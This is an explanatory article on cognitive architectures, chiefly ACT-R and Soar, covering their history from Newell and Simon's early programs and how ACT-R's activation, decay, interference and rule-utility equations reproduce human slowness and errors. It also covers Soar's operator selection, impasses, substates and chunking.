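# Cognitive architectures and human-level AI: their goals, their designs, and why some reproduce human limits

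## What a cognitive architecture is and what it is for

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and learning mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour on many different tasks once it has the relevant knowledge. Researchers use the term both for a theory of how a mind works and for the computer program that implements it. The two best-known examples are ACT-R and Soar. The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly to model human thinking. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, and its developers have mostly aimed to build artificial agents with human abilities. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures, at least a third of which were active at the time.

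Some designers of cognitive architectures work hard to make their programs slow, forgetful and error-prone in the ways people are. Whether this makes sense depends on what an architecture is for, and designers build them for several different purposes.

### Fixed structure and knowledge

The word "architecture" comes from computing, where it means the hardware that stays the same while the programs change. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied the term to the mind, defining its architecture as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". Everything else a person brings to a task is knowledge. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, put this as a formula, behaviour = architecture × content. The two terms are multiplied because an architecture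 with no content does nothing.

*Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013), a tutorial for outsiders, gives six production rules that suffice for adding numbers of any length. A production rule is an if-then unit of know-how. When its "if" part matches the information currently available, the rule can "fire", meaning that its "then" part takes effect. The rules are for writing the answer on paper, and adding 36 and 23 in the head differs only in that the digits have to stay in memory.

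At the start, working memory (the information currently available to guide the next step) holds only the goal of adding 36 and 23. One rule matches that goal. It sets a smaller goal of working through the columns and records that no column is done yet. A second rule selects the next column from the right. A third handles columns whose digits sum to less than ten, so it adds 6 and 3 and makes 9 the units digit. The second rule then fires again, and the third adds 3 and 2 to get 5. Once no columns remain, one rule ends the smaller goal and another ends the whole task. The process takes seven firings and uses five of the six rules. The unused rule handles carrying, which 36 plus 27 would require.

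This relies on two long-term stores. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences, such as the fact that 6 and 3 make 9. *ACT* (Anderson, 1996) uses 3 + 4 = 7 as an example of a chunk, the unit of declarative memory in ACT-R. Procedural memory holds know-how, here the six rules. Soar did not separate the two in 1989, when it had a single long-term memory made up entirely of production rules. Its developers have since added separate memories for facts and for past episodes, as *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes.

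The facts and rules in the example are knowledge, and the architecture is the machinery that stores them, compares the rules with working memory, and determines what happens when several match and how long each step takes. It also includes any process that turns experience into new knowledge. In Whitehill's example, someone who repeatedly adds 36 and 23 may form a single new rule that gives 59 directly. The same architecture can do long division if it is given the rules for it. A cognitive model is a program that does one such task and that a researcher checks against human data. One architecture can support any number of these models.

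This division explains why human limits interest people who study architectures. Newell and colleagues argue that if the architecture did its job perfectly, one could predict what people do from their goals, their task and their knowledge, and the architecture would never be visible. An adult who knows how to add would say 59. Real people take time to add, and sometimes they drop a carry. Newell and colleagues list slow processing, memory errors, slips of the tongue, perceptual illusions and irrational decisions as places where the architecture "shows through". They add that the architecture is only part of the cause, since drugs or an imperfect cornea can also affect behaviour.

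Their best example is a memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. People see a short list of letters, such as H, P, Z, and then a single letter, and must say as fast as they can whether it was on the list. They take about 400 milliseconds plus 40 for each item, or about 520 for a list of three. In ACT*, the predecessor of ACT-R, a production rule needs about 100 milliseconds to fire, so a model that checked the items one rule at a time would be far too slow. The explanation has to come from some faster part of the architecture. This kind of argument is much weaker when people have a minute or two, because they can then do the task in many ways, and which one they use depends mostly on what they know.

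### From problem-solving programs to unified theories

The idea of building a whole mind grew out of programs for solving puzzles. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's career, starts this history with the Logic Theorist, which Newell wrote with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. In August 1956 it produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, taken from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It searched for proofs using rules of thumb because its makers thought people did the same.

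Newell and Simon then compared the program with transcripts of people thinking aloud over logic problems, and found that it did not fit very well. People were more goal-directed, choosing steps that would shrink the gap between where they were and where they wanted to be. Newell, Shaw and Simon built this strategy, means-ends analysis, into the General Problem Solver, which they began in 1957. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with someone in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than two thousand miles, so the program selects a flight. Boarding a flight requires being at the airport with a ticket, so meeting those conditions becomes a new problem, which the program approaches in the same way.

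Production rules entered psychology when this account also fell short. In transcripts of people working on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, many decisions seemed to come from separate pieces of knowledge, each applied whenever the situation was right, rather than from means-ends analysis. So Newell and Simon wrote down the conditions and the chosen operation for each decision. The resulting list was in effect a set of production rules, a name that comes from Emil Post's earlier work in logic. The format that ACT-R and Soar later adopted began as a notation for human data.

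In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a set of symposium papers, praising them warmly but doubting that they would ever add up to a coherent whole. Psychologists had become very good at discovering effects, and Newell listed 59 of them, including Sternberg's. To make sense of the effects, psychologists posed either-or questions, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel, and one memory store or two. Newell listed 24 of these and thought that they mostly became less clear over time. For example, a new article in *Science* addressed why people find it hard to report sounds from the left and right ears in alternation. Work on that question went back 18 years and ran to some hundreds of papers, and Newell was confident that the new article would not settle it either.

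The problem, according to Newell, was that people can do the same task in many ways, depending on their goals, their background knowledge and small details of the set-up. An experimenter who does not know which method a subject used cannot interpret the subject's timings. Averaging over people who used different methods gives meaningless results or, worse, a false regularity. Theories of the day typically described one or two mechanisms but left out what Newell called the control structure, which determines which operation comes next. As long as it was missing, someone could always think of another way the subject might have done the task.

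The paper proposed three remedies:

- Build complete models, meaning programs that actually carry out the experimental task, control structure included. Production systems were the only model of human control that Newell knew of.
- Pick one complicated task and explain all of it. Newell suggested chess. A partial example was Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on multiplying numbers such as 17 and 638 in the head, which took the duration of each mental step from separate small experiments and did not tune them to fit the multiplication times.
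- Keep the many small experiments, but write a single program that does them all, including taking in the instructions for each one.

A single program for many tasks is more or less a cognitive architecture, and Newell spent much of the rest of his career on the idea. His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* states it most fully, listing the demands that any unified theory should meet and offering Soar as a candidate. Lehman and colleagues give the core of the argument. Psychologists and linguists have found many reliable regularities, such as the time it takes to move a pointer to a target of a given size and distance, and the trouble nearly everyone has with the grammatical sentence "Without her contributions failed to come in". But each field explains its own regularities with its own small theory, which Newell called a microtheory, and nothing forces these theories to fit together.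 Since a single mind produces all of the behaviour, the true explanations must at least be compatible. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw in which every discipline has cut up its own part of the picture in its own way, and the only way to find out whether the pieces fit is to try to assemble the whole thing.

Simon disagreed with Newell about where to put the effort. In his 1991 autobiography, which Laird and Rosenbloom quote, he defended programs that each simulate people on many tasks without attempting "the whole mind." He hoped that general principles would emerge from a collection of good smaller programs. Laird and Rosenbloom attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about which approach would be most productive, and the two men remained close friends.

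Simon's position has a fair amount of merit. Newell and colleagues concede that much of mental life depends mainly on goals, situation and background knowledge. They compare the architecture to biochemistry, in that cognition depends on it but most of the study of behaviour can go on without it. Newell also admitted in 1973 that the number of possible control schemes is immense and that almost any method will run in any of them. Getting the right answers is therefore weak evidence that a program works as a mind does. Newell replied that the schemes differ in how long things take and how much they load memory, so a large and varied enough set of tasks would tell them apart. If that is right, the case for a unified theory of the human mind depends heavily on matching people in detail, including their slowness and mistakes.

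### Four aims for AI and three goals for an architecture

The requirement to reproduce human errors applies to only one of the goals AI researchers might have. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook distinguishes systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally and act rationally. Kotseruba and Tsotsos find architectures of all four kinds, and associate matching human errors with the first. A system that thinks like a human should go wrong where people typically do. In the addition example, it should be slower when there is a carry and should sometimes forget it. A system that acts like a human only has to behave like one, so it doesn't matter whether any slips it makes come from a random number generator or an overloaded memory. Thinking rationally requires correct and consistent conclusions, and acting rationally requires sensible behaviour given what the system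 knows, so a dropped carry is a bug in both kinds of system.

People who build cognitive architectures have three goals that are easy to confuse: explaining how people think, building capable agents, and reaching general intelligence. The goals differ in what counts as failure. A program that adds any two numbers instantly and perfectly fails as an explanation of human arithmetic but succeeds as part of a useful agent. It provides very little evidence of general intelligence, because it doesn't show whether the same machinery could learn something quite different.

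Researchers have merged the goals of building general intelligence and explaining human cognition from the start. Newell described the General Problem Solver both as an attempt at a general intelligent system and as a theory of human problem solving. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented their system as an architecture for general intelligence, and nine years later the *Gentle Introduction* called the same system an architecture for human cognition. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give modelling the human mind as the field's ultimate goal and add that this will bring human-level AI closer. It may, but that is a separate claim, since someone could understand human memory very well and still not know how to build a good robot.

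Ron Sun, who developed the architecture CLARION, distinguishes AI's engineering approach from a scientific one, in which an architecture must model the processes that produce human behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined, only a small number explicitly pursue general intelligence, among them Soar and ACT-R. Many of the rest concentrate on a single ability, such as attention or emotion, or on one application, such as the visual inspection of surfaces.

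Whatever the goal, a designer has to decide how the system will represent what it knows. Symbolic designs use explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, as in the addition example. Emergent designs spread knowledge across a network of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and acquire it through training. Hybrid designs combine the two and are the largest group in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's sample. These labels are loose. Developers chose the label for their own architecture in only 34 of the 84 cases, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos class both ACT-R and Soar as hybrids although only ACT-R's developers call their system one.

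## ACT-R: building a model of the human mind, limits included

ACT-R is a hybrid because it attaches numbers to explicit facts and rules like those in the addition example. The numbers determine which facts and rules the program uses and how quickly it gets to them. Most of the human limits that ACT-R reproduces come from these numbers.

The official tutorial for ACT-R (2011) describes it as a theory of the brain's structure that "explains how it achieves human cognition". Researchers use the ACT-R software to write models that explain how people perform one task and may also predict how they will perform others. Models written in Drexel University's *Java ACT-R*, a Java version of the software, should likewise do tasks "as much like humans as possible". In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Soar's co-creator Laird (2021) gives modelling human behaviour as ACT-R's primary goal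 and building practical agents as a secondary one.

ACT stands for Adaptive Control of Thought and the R for "rational". In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace the system back to a 1973 program called Human Associative Memory, which simulated only memory for facts. Anderson added production rules in 1976. Ritter and colleagues think that ACT-R is still strongest at modelling memory because it began as a model of memory.

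### One cycle

ACT-R consists of modules that each do one kind of work, such as seeing, moving the hands, retrieving facts from declarative memory or keeping track of the current goal. Each module has one or more buffers, each holding a single chunk. The production rules can test only the contents of the buffers, which together make up working memory, and have no access to what goes on inside the modules. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, compare this with sight, where people are aware of the object they are attending to but not of everything in the visual field.

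One cycle goes as follows:

1. The modules put chunks into their buffers.
2. ACT-R compares all of its production rules with the buffers at the same time.
3. If several rules match, it selects the one with the highest utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has worked before.
4. That rule fires. It can change what is in the buffers or send a request to a module, for example to fetch a fact or press a key.
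5. The modules carry out their requests in parallel while the next cycle begins.

Each cycle is assumed to take about 50 milliseconds, a figure that the developers of Soar and several other architectures have also arrived at. ACT-R's developers locate the selection of rules in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) cites a model of the neurons there that gives 34 to 44 milliseconds for simple rules and 59 to 73 for complex ones, so 50 is a reasonable average for a cycle time that probably varies.

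*Activation and Context* (2005), a later unit of the ACT-R tutorial, gives a full timeline of one model's run. The model's declarative memory contains a list of sentences about people and places, such as "A hippie is in the park". A sentence appears on the screen, and the model has to press one key if it was on the list and another if it was not. For "The lawyer is in the store", which was on the list, the first two rules find the word "lawyer" and shift attention to it. The visual module takes 85 milliseconds to identify the word, and two more rules look up its meaning and place it in the goal buffer. The model then does the same with "store". At 520 milliseconds it selects a rule that starts retrieving a sentence about the lawyer from declarative memory. Once the sentence is retrieved, another rule finds that it matches the one on the screen, and the model presses the key.

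The whole trial takes 1,084 milliseconds, compared with about 1,110 for people in the original experiment. Nine rules take 450 milliseconds, vision takes 170, the hand takes 210 and the search for the sentence takes 254. Only the search time varies across the sentences on the list, and it depends on activation.

### Forgetting

Activation is a number that belongs to each chunk in declarative memory and determines whether ACT-R can retrieve the chunk and how long this takes. Its first component, base-level activation, depends on when the model used the chunk in the past:

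B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the seconds since each use, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the rate of decay, which is 0.5 by default. At that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age.

If the model used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1. These add up to 1.416, and the logarithm of that sum, 0.35, is the fact's activation. If the model then goes 100 seconds without using the fact, the ages become 101, 110 and 200 seconds, the contributions shrink to about 0.100, 0.095 and 0.071, and activation falls to −1.33. Most of the drop comes from the most recent use, whose contribution falls from 1 to about 0.1.

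Activation falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For a fact that the model has used only once, every tenfold increase in the time since that use lowers activation by 1.15 units, so activation falls as much between one second and ten seconds as between day 10 and day 100. Practice also has diminishing returns. Anderson and colleagues show that at a steady rate of practice, activation grows with about half the logarithm of the number of uses, so going from 10 uses to 20 raises it as much as going from 100 to 200.

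Two more equations turn activation into behaviour. The first gives the probability of recall:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

A is the chunk's total activation, which in this example is just the base level. The threshold τ is the lowest activation at which retrieval succeeds. Activation fluctuates randomly, and s sets the size of the fluctuations. With a threshold of −1 and a typical s of 0.4, the fact in the example starts with a 97% chance of recall, which falls to 31% after the idle 100 seconds.

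The second equation gives the time that recall takes:

T = F × e^(−A)

F is a scaling factor in seconds. Whatever its value, the drop in activation from 0.35 to −1.33 makes recall about 5.3 times slower. Anderson and colleagues found that F is near 0.35 × e^τ in most models, so recalling a chunk exactly at the threshold τ takes about 0.35 seconds. In the example, that makes F about 0.13 seconds, and recall time rises from 0.09 to 0.48 seconds.

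These times are for average activation, and an experimenter would see a smaller slowdown. Once the fact's average activation falls below the threshold, the model can recall the fact only when a random fluctuation raises its activation back above the threshold, and such a recall takes at most 0.35 seconds. A failed search takes exactly 0.35 seconds.

ACT-R never erases anything from declarative memory. A forgotten fact is one with too little activation to retrieve, and a single new use brings it most of the way back. If the model in the example recalls the fact, its activation one second later is 0.23. The equation also doesn't specify what causes the decline. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (Stocco, Rice and colleagues, 2023) explains that the decay rate combines the effects of several processes, including biological decay and interference from newer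 memories, and that ACT-R does not specify a particular mix. Anderson derived the formula from the odds that a fact will be needed again given its past use, so decay may well be useful, but the formula gives the same predictions whether or not it is.

It does get one well-known result wrong. Suppose that a model sees a word twice and takes a test 100 seconds after the second time. If the two presentations were 10 seconds apart, the word's activation at the test is −1.63. If they were 100 seconds apart it is −1.77, because the first presentation is older. So the equation predicts worse recall for the wider gap, whereas people do better with it, which is why cramming works poorly. This is the spacing effect. As Stocco and colleagues explain, Philip Pavlik and Anderson fixed the problem in 2005 by giving every use its own decay rate:

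d = c × e^B + α

B is the base-level activation at the moment of that use, and c and α are constants. The trace left by a use decays faster if the fact is still fresh, so cramming leaves traces that don't last. The constant α differs between people but is stable for the same person across sessions and materials. According to *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, a 2025 paper that relates forgetting to brain activity, a learning task can now measure a person's speed of forgetting in under 15 minutes.

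The standard equation can also fit poorly when a skill involves many steps. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter wrote a model of a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. Without decay, the model fitted people's learning well over the first four trials, but matching how people later lost the skill required modifying the retention equation.

### Interference

A memory's activation also depends on what the model is currently thinking about. Each chunk in the goal buffer acts as a cue and adds activation to the facts that contain it:

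A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

W is the weight of a cue and S is the strength of its link to the fact. The weights add up to 1 by default, so when there are more cues each of them helps less. The strength of a link is

S = Sₘₐₓ − ln(fan)

where the fan is the number of facts that contain the cue. Sₘₐₓ is a constant, usually between 1.5 and 2.

This produces interference, because the more facts share a cue, the less the cue helps with any of them. In the sentence task, the lawyer and the store each appear in one sentence. The tutorial's version of the formula also counts a concept's link to itself, so both have a fan of 2. With Sₘₐₓ at 1.6, each link has a strength of 0.907. Each cue has a weight of one half, so the sentence's activation is also 0.907, and with F at 0.63 the search takes 254 milliseconds, as in the timeline above.

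The hippie appears in three sentences and the bank in two. "The hippie is in the bank" is also on the list, but its links have strengths of only 0.214 and 0.501, so its activation is 0.358 and the search takes 441 milliseconds. The two sentences are equally well learned, since their base-level activation is the same, but this one takes 187 milliseconds longer because the hippie is linked to more places. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the fan effect.

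Sentences that were not on the list take longer still. Given "The giant is in the bank", the model retrieves another sentence about the giant or the bank, detects the mismatch, and presses the "no" key. That sentence shares only one cue with the question, so it has less activation and takes longer to retrieve. The modeller had to design this strategy to match people, who take longer to reject false sentences whose words appeared in more of the true ones. If the model answered "no" whenever a search failed, it would take the same time over every false sentence, because the threshold sets how long every failed search lasts.

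### Slips

So far the model can fail to remember something but can't remember it wrongly. Recalling the wrong fact requires another mechanism, partial matching, which lets ACT-R retrieve a chunk that is only similar to the one a rule asked for. Suppose that the list contained "The titan is in the bank" and the question is about a giant in the bank. Someone might easily answer yes. With partial matching, the sentence about the titan becomes a candidate and pays a penalty for the mismatch:

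A = B + (activation from cues) + P × M + noise

M is the similarity between what the rule requested and what the chunk contains. By default, it is 0 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete mismatch. P sets how much similarity matters. If the rule requests several things, the penalties add up. ACT-R then retrieves the chunk with the highest total, if that total is above the threshold.

The ACT-R tutorial shows how this produces errors, using a small model that has to recall nine digits in groups of three, (123) (456) (789). In one run it produced (123) (465) (78). For the fifth digit, the chunk for 5 matched perfectly but had a random fluctuation of −0.241. The chunk for 6 had a penalty of 0.5 for being in the wrong position, but a fluctuation of +0.465 brought its total to −0.035. This was higher than the total for 5, so the model recalled 6. For the last digit, the chunk for 9 had a fluctuation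 of −0.594, which put it below the threshold of −0.5, and no other chunk qualified. The model searched for 1.6 seconds and retrieved nothing.

Both kinds of error look human. People swap neighbouring digits more often than distant ones, and the model would too, because neighbouring positions have a similarity of −0.5 and the first and third positions have −1. Noise and partial matching guarantee that slips will happen and that they will tend to involve similar things, but the modeller chose the similarities, and nobody fitted this model's errors to data.

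### Choosing rules and merging them

Rules have a utility rather than an activation. It too fluctuates randomly, and ACT-R selects the matching rule whose utility is highest at that moment, which is usually but not always the best one. The probability of selecting rule 1 is

P(rule 1) = e^(U₁/q) / (e^(U₁/q) + e^(U₂/q) + …)

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the average utilities of the rules that match and q is the amount of noise.

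In the 2004 version of ACT-R, the utility of a rule was U = PG − C, where P was the estimated probability of reaching the goal if the rule fired, G the value of the goal, and C the expected cost, usually in time. Anderson and colleagues applied this to a 1964 experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up, when one of them did so 90% of the time. The best strategy is to choose that button on every trial, which is right 90% of the time. The model starts with no preference between the buttons and learns from its successes and failures. Given enough trials, it would settle on choosing the likelier button 86% of the time and be right on about 79% of trials. People often do much the same, choosing an option about as often as it is correct.

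ACT-R has since changed the formula. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of university course notes, gives the current one. Whenever a reward arrives, every rule that fired recently gets an update:

new U = U + a × (R − Δt − U)

R is the size of the reward, Δt is the time between the rule's firing and the reward, and a is the learning rate. If a rule starts with a utility of 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the rule fires, the first reward raises the utility to 1.6 and the second to 2.88. After many more, it approaches 8. Rules that fire long before the reward end up with lower utilities, so the model comes to prefer quick methods. According to the course notes, there is "no strong theory or evidence" for any particular scheme of this kind, which is presumably why one could be replaced with another.

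Practice also creates new rules. When two rules fire one after the other, ACT-R tries to merge them into one. Anderson and colleagues use the example of someone who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first, one rule requests the word's partner from declarative memory, and a second rule types the result. The merged rule types "7" in response to "vanilla". This saves one cycle and, more importantly, a retrieval from declarative memory, which takes time and can fail.

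The merged rule doesn't take over immediately. In the 2004 version, its estimated chance of success starts at zero, and each time the same pair of rules fires again, the estimate closes 5% of the remaining gap to that of the rule it would replace. After 14 repetitions it is about halfway there. Some pairs can't merge. If the first rule makes the eyes read a word and the second responds to it, a merged rule would have to respond before the word had been read, and ACT-R "would wind up hallucinating the identity of the word".

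This is why beginners are slow, and Anderson and colleagues' model of a radar operator shows the process in detail. The task, simplified from one on US Navy ships, is to identify aircraft on a screen using the mouse and function keys. The model starts with the instructions in declarative memory and a set of general rules for following instructions, which is fairly close to Newell's 1973 proposal for a single program that takes in the instructions for each experiment. At first, the model takes 1.74 seconds between the last two keystrokes when it classifies an aircraft. In that time it fetches the next instruction several times, fails to retrieve the location of "Save" on the menu, and searches the menu from the left. With practice it retrieves the location from memory, and the steps merge until it needs only two rules. The gap is then 0.3 seconds, all of it taken up by the finger returning,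 starting to move and striking the key.

### Two things at once, and too many things in mind

ACT-R has two serial bottlenecks. It fires only one rule per cycle, and each buffer holds only one chunk. Modules can run at the same time, so a model can reach for a key while retrieving a fact, but it can't retrieve two facts at once or make two decisions in the same 50 milliseconds.

How much this slows down someone doing two tasks depends on when each task needs the central system. Eric Schumacher and colleagues trained people to press a key according to where something appeared on a screen, and to say a word according to the pitch of a tone. The tasks took 279 and 445 milliseconds separately, and 283 and 456 when both signals came at once, so doing them together was barely slower. In the ACT-R model, each well-practised task needs the central system for a single rule. Recognising a tone takes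 longer than noticing a position, so the two rules are rarely due at the same time. When they are, one waits for at most 50 milliseconds. Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues later found some interference even after extensive practice. They put the delay within that limit, more likely at 20 to 40 milliseconds, but argued against a central bottleneck.

Less practised tasks interfere with each other more often because they need a series of rules and many retrievals from declarative memory. Tasks that need the same module also interfere more often. Ritter and colleagues describe a model by Dario Salvucci that drives a simulated car. When the model is also given knowledge of how to dial a phone, it predicts how dialling affects the driving, because both activities need the same eyes, hands and rules.

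ACT-R's buffers limit its working memory. Someone adding 64 and 36 in their head has to remember the sum of one column while working on the other. With so few buffers, an ACT-R model often has to put intermediate results into declarative memory, where they decay like anything else, and fetch them back later. How much a model can keep in mind therefore depends largely on how much it can revisit before those memories drop below the retrieval threshold. Laird considers this limit the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar, whose working memory has no size limit. He adds that ACT-R's limits lead people who build practical applications to add buffers for the task at hand. An ACT-R model of language processing, for example, may have several of its own. How strict the limit is therefore depends on which buffers the modeller includes.

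ACT-R's buffers also don't capture how items gradually fade from human working memory. In *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture*, Thomson and Lebiere (2026) point out that a chunk is either in a buffer, where it counts fully as a cue, or not there at all. By default, chunks don't fade while they are in a buffer. Lebiere has been one of ACT-R's main developers since the 1990s. ACT-Up is a simplified relative of ACT-R without buffers or built-in production rules. In its new version, items in working memory lose strength gradually, lasting about 18 seconds without rehearsal, and can optionally fade faster when there are more of them.

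### Built-in limits and fitted numbers

A modeller who uses ACT-R can't avoid some human limits. Unused facts lose activation, and only one rule can fire at a time. But how large the effects of these limits are, and sometimes whether they appear at all, depends on parameters the modeller sets.

| Quantity | What it affects | Typical values | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle time | Delay for each rule, and for two tasks at once | 50 ms | Fixed |
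| Decay rate, d | How fast activation falls | 0.5 | Default |
| Activation noise, s | Random lapses and slips | 0.15 to 0.4 | Usually a standard value |
| Threshold, τ | How weak a memory can be before recall fails | −0.5 and 1.0, for example | Estimated for each task |
| Time factor, F | How long recall takes | 0.63 to 1.0 seconds | Estimated, or calculated from τ |
| Maximum link strength, Sₘₐₓ | How much cues help | 1.5 to 2 | Estimated |
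| Similarities, M | Which wrong fact comes to mind | 0 to −1 | Chosen by the modeller |

Predicted recall depends heavily on the threshold. In the worked example, recall fell from 97% to 31% with a threshold of −1. With the same history and decay, it would fall from 99.7% to 84% with a threshold of −2, and from 70% to 4% with a threshold of 0. ACT-R predicts that recall gets worse, but the percentages are mostly a product of fitting, at least until someone has set the threshold using different data.

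Anderson and colleagues complain that most models in psychology are tested by "postdiction", in which a researcher collects data, adjusts the parameters and reports how well the model fits. They want predictions in advance, because it is expensive to run an experiment on every possible teaching method and impossible to stage a war to calibrate a military simulation. In the radar model they therefore kept nearly all parameters at standard values, estimating only the threshold and the 200 milliseconds the model takes to understand a term on the screen. They also gave the model perfect recall of the instructions, which people do not have.

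Even good data may not determine the parameters. Adding 0.69 to the activation of every fact and doubling F leaves all recall times unchanged. If the threshold also goes up by 0.69, the recall probabilities stay the same too. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter needs a record of when the person last used each fact, which often isn't available. In *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model*, van der Velde, Sense and colleagues (2022) simulated 25 people with known parameters and tried to recover the values from the simulated responses. They recovered some very accurately, but F and the average activations were harder to recover because a change in one could partly make up for a change in another. They also suggest that F reflects how cautious a person is about answering. If so, it would shift with mood and circumstances and would not be part of the fixed architecture.

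Modellers also make choices that don't look like parameters, such as which facts and rules to give the model. In one exercise in the ACT-R tutorial, students reproduce the mistakes that four-year-olds make in adding small numbers. They can adjust the noise, the threshold, the starting activations and the similarity between every pair of digits. The similarities alone are 45 free numbers. The tutorial calls fitting all 45 "just not reasonable" and recommends calculating similarity from the difference between the two digits. Modellers can also leave mechanisms out. Ritter and colleagues list partial matching and forgetting among those that not all models use. A model without partial matching will never mistake one item for a similar one, such as a titan for a giant.

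## Soar: building human abilities without insisting on human limits

Soar's developers mainly try to reproduce human abilities, whereas ACT-R's try to match how people actually behave. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird's 2022 overview, describes the aim as building AI agents "whose cognitive characteristics and capabilities approach those found in humans". Researchers have also used Soar to model people, for example on a word-association test, but most of the work has gone into agents.

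Soar's website describes the ultimate in intelligence as complete rationality, which means using everything a system knows on every task. This is out of reach, because finding the relevant knowledge gets harder as the system knows more, takes on more kinds of task and has less time to respond. Soar's developers therefore settle for an approximation. Soar's main principle is that an agent makes every decision by combining whatever relevant knowledge it has at that moment, and never follows a fixed sequence that it can't interrupt. Two more principles, functionality and performance, don't require an agent to fail where people do. Functionality means that Soar should have the basic capabilities needed for everything human cognition can do, including planning, comprehension and all forms of learning. Performance means that the basic operations, such as retrieving knowledge and making decisions,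 should run efficiently on a computer.

The 50-millisecond cycle is therefore a deadline in a Soar agent, unlike in an ACT-R model. Laird thinks an agent has to finish a cycle in about that time to keep up with the world. Soar does this even with millions of items in long-term memory, and it can run hundreds or thousands of times faster than human thought.

### One decision

Soar treats all deliberate behaviour as selecting and applying operators. An operator is a physical action, such as turning a robot, or a mental one, such as adding two numbers. The Soar manual's example is a toy problem in which three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table and the goal is to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom.

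A decision cycle starts with input from the senses, which this program doesn't need because its blocks exist only in working memory. Rules then propose operators. One rule amounts to "if two blocks are clear, suggest moving the first onto the second". With three clear blocks, it matches in six ways, and Soar fires all six matches at once, proposing six moves.

Other rules evaluate the proposed operators by creating preferences, such as that one operator is better than another, that one is the best, or that Soar must not select one. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select a single operator. In the manual's program, the preferences make all six moves equally good, so Soar selects one at random. Soar can reach the goal in two moves only if it starts by moving B onto C. If it moves A onto B first, it has to take A off again later. A programmer could add a rule that rejects any move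 that doesn't put a block into its final position in the tower, and Soar would then start with B every time.

Once Soar has selected the move, more rules apply it, recording that B is on C instead of the table and that C is no longer clear. If the agent had a real arm, Soar would send it a command at the end of the cycle. Then the next cycle begins.

In ACT-R, a rule includes its own action, so selecting a rule determines what the model does next. A Soar rule only contributes knowledge to the decision, so all the matching rules can fire together. Proposals and preferences last only as long as the situation that produced them. If someone removes a block, every proposal that involves it disappears.

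### Impasses and substates

So far the agent has known enough to make its decision. When it doesn't, Soar reaches an impasse. There are three main kinds:

- No rule proposes an operator.
- Rules propose several operators, and the preferences conflict or don't decide between them.
- Soar selects an operator but doesn't have the rules to carry it out straight away.

Soar responds to each impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original state, where it tries to resolve the impasse. The same decision cycle runs in the substate, and the agent can use any method it knows, such as planning, searching its memories or asking a person. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another substate below the first.

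Without any preferences, the blocks program would leave Soar with six proposals and no way to choose among them. In the substate, an agent that has a model of what its moves do can simulate each one and continue from there until it reaches the goal. It finds that moving B onto C leads to the goal and creates a preference for that move in the original state. Soar then selects the move and deletes the substate.

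The third kind of impasse lets an agent break a large action into smaller ones. An agent controlling a robot arm may have an operator for moving a block but no rule that moves it in one step. In the substate, the agent selects an operator for picking the block up and then one for putting it down. Picking it up leads to a further substate, with operators for moving and closing the gripper. Sometimes the impasse arises only because the action takes time, and the agent waits.

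The agent keeps noticing changes in the world during an impasse. In an example from the manual, an agent is deciding whether to move block A or block B when a child throws A out of the window. The question no longer matters, so Soar drops the substate.

An ACT-R modeller who wants this kind of planning has to write rules to manage it and has very few places to keep the intermediate steps. Soar starts the process automatically, and Laird considers this the reason planning and reasoning about one's own reasoning are easier in Soar.

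### Chunking

Substates take time, so Soar can learn to avoid repeating them. Whenever a substate produces a result, a process called chunking creates a rule that gives the same result directly. The new rule is called a chunk, although in ACT-R a chunk is a fact.

Soar works backwards from the result through the rules that led to it. The features of the original situation that the result depended on become the new rule's conditions, and Soar leaves out everything that existed only inside the substate. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, gives an example from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. Five rules fired to determine where the gripper should go, and Soar learned a single chunk that replaces them the next time. Roughly, if the agent is picking up a clear block, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the chunk directs the gripper to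 move above that block.

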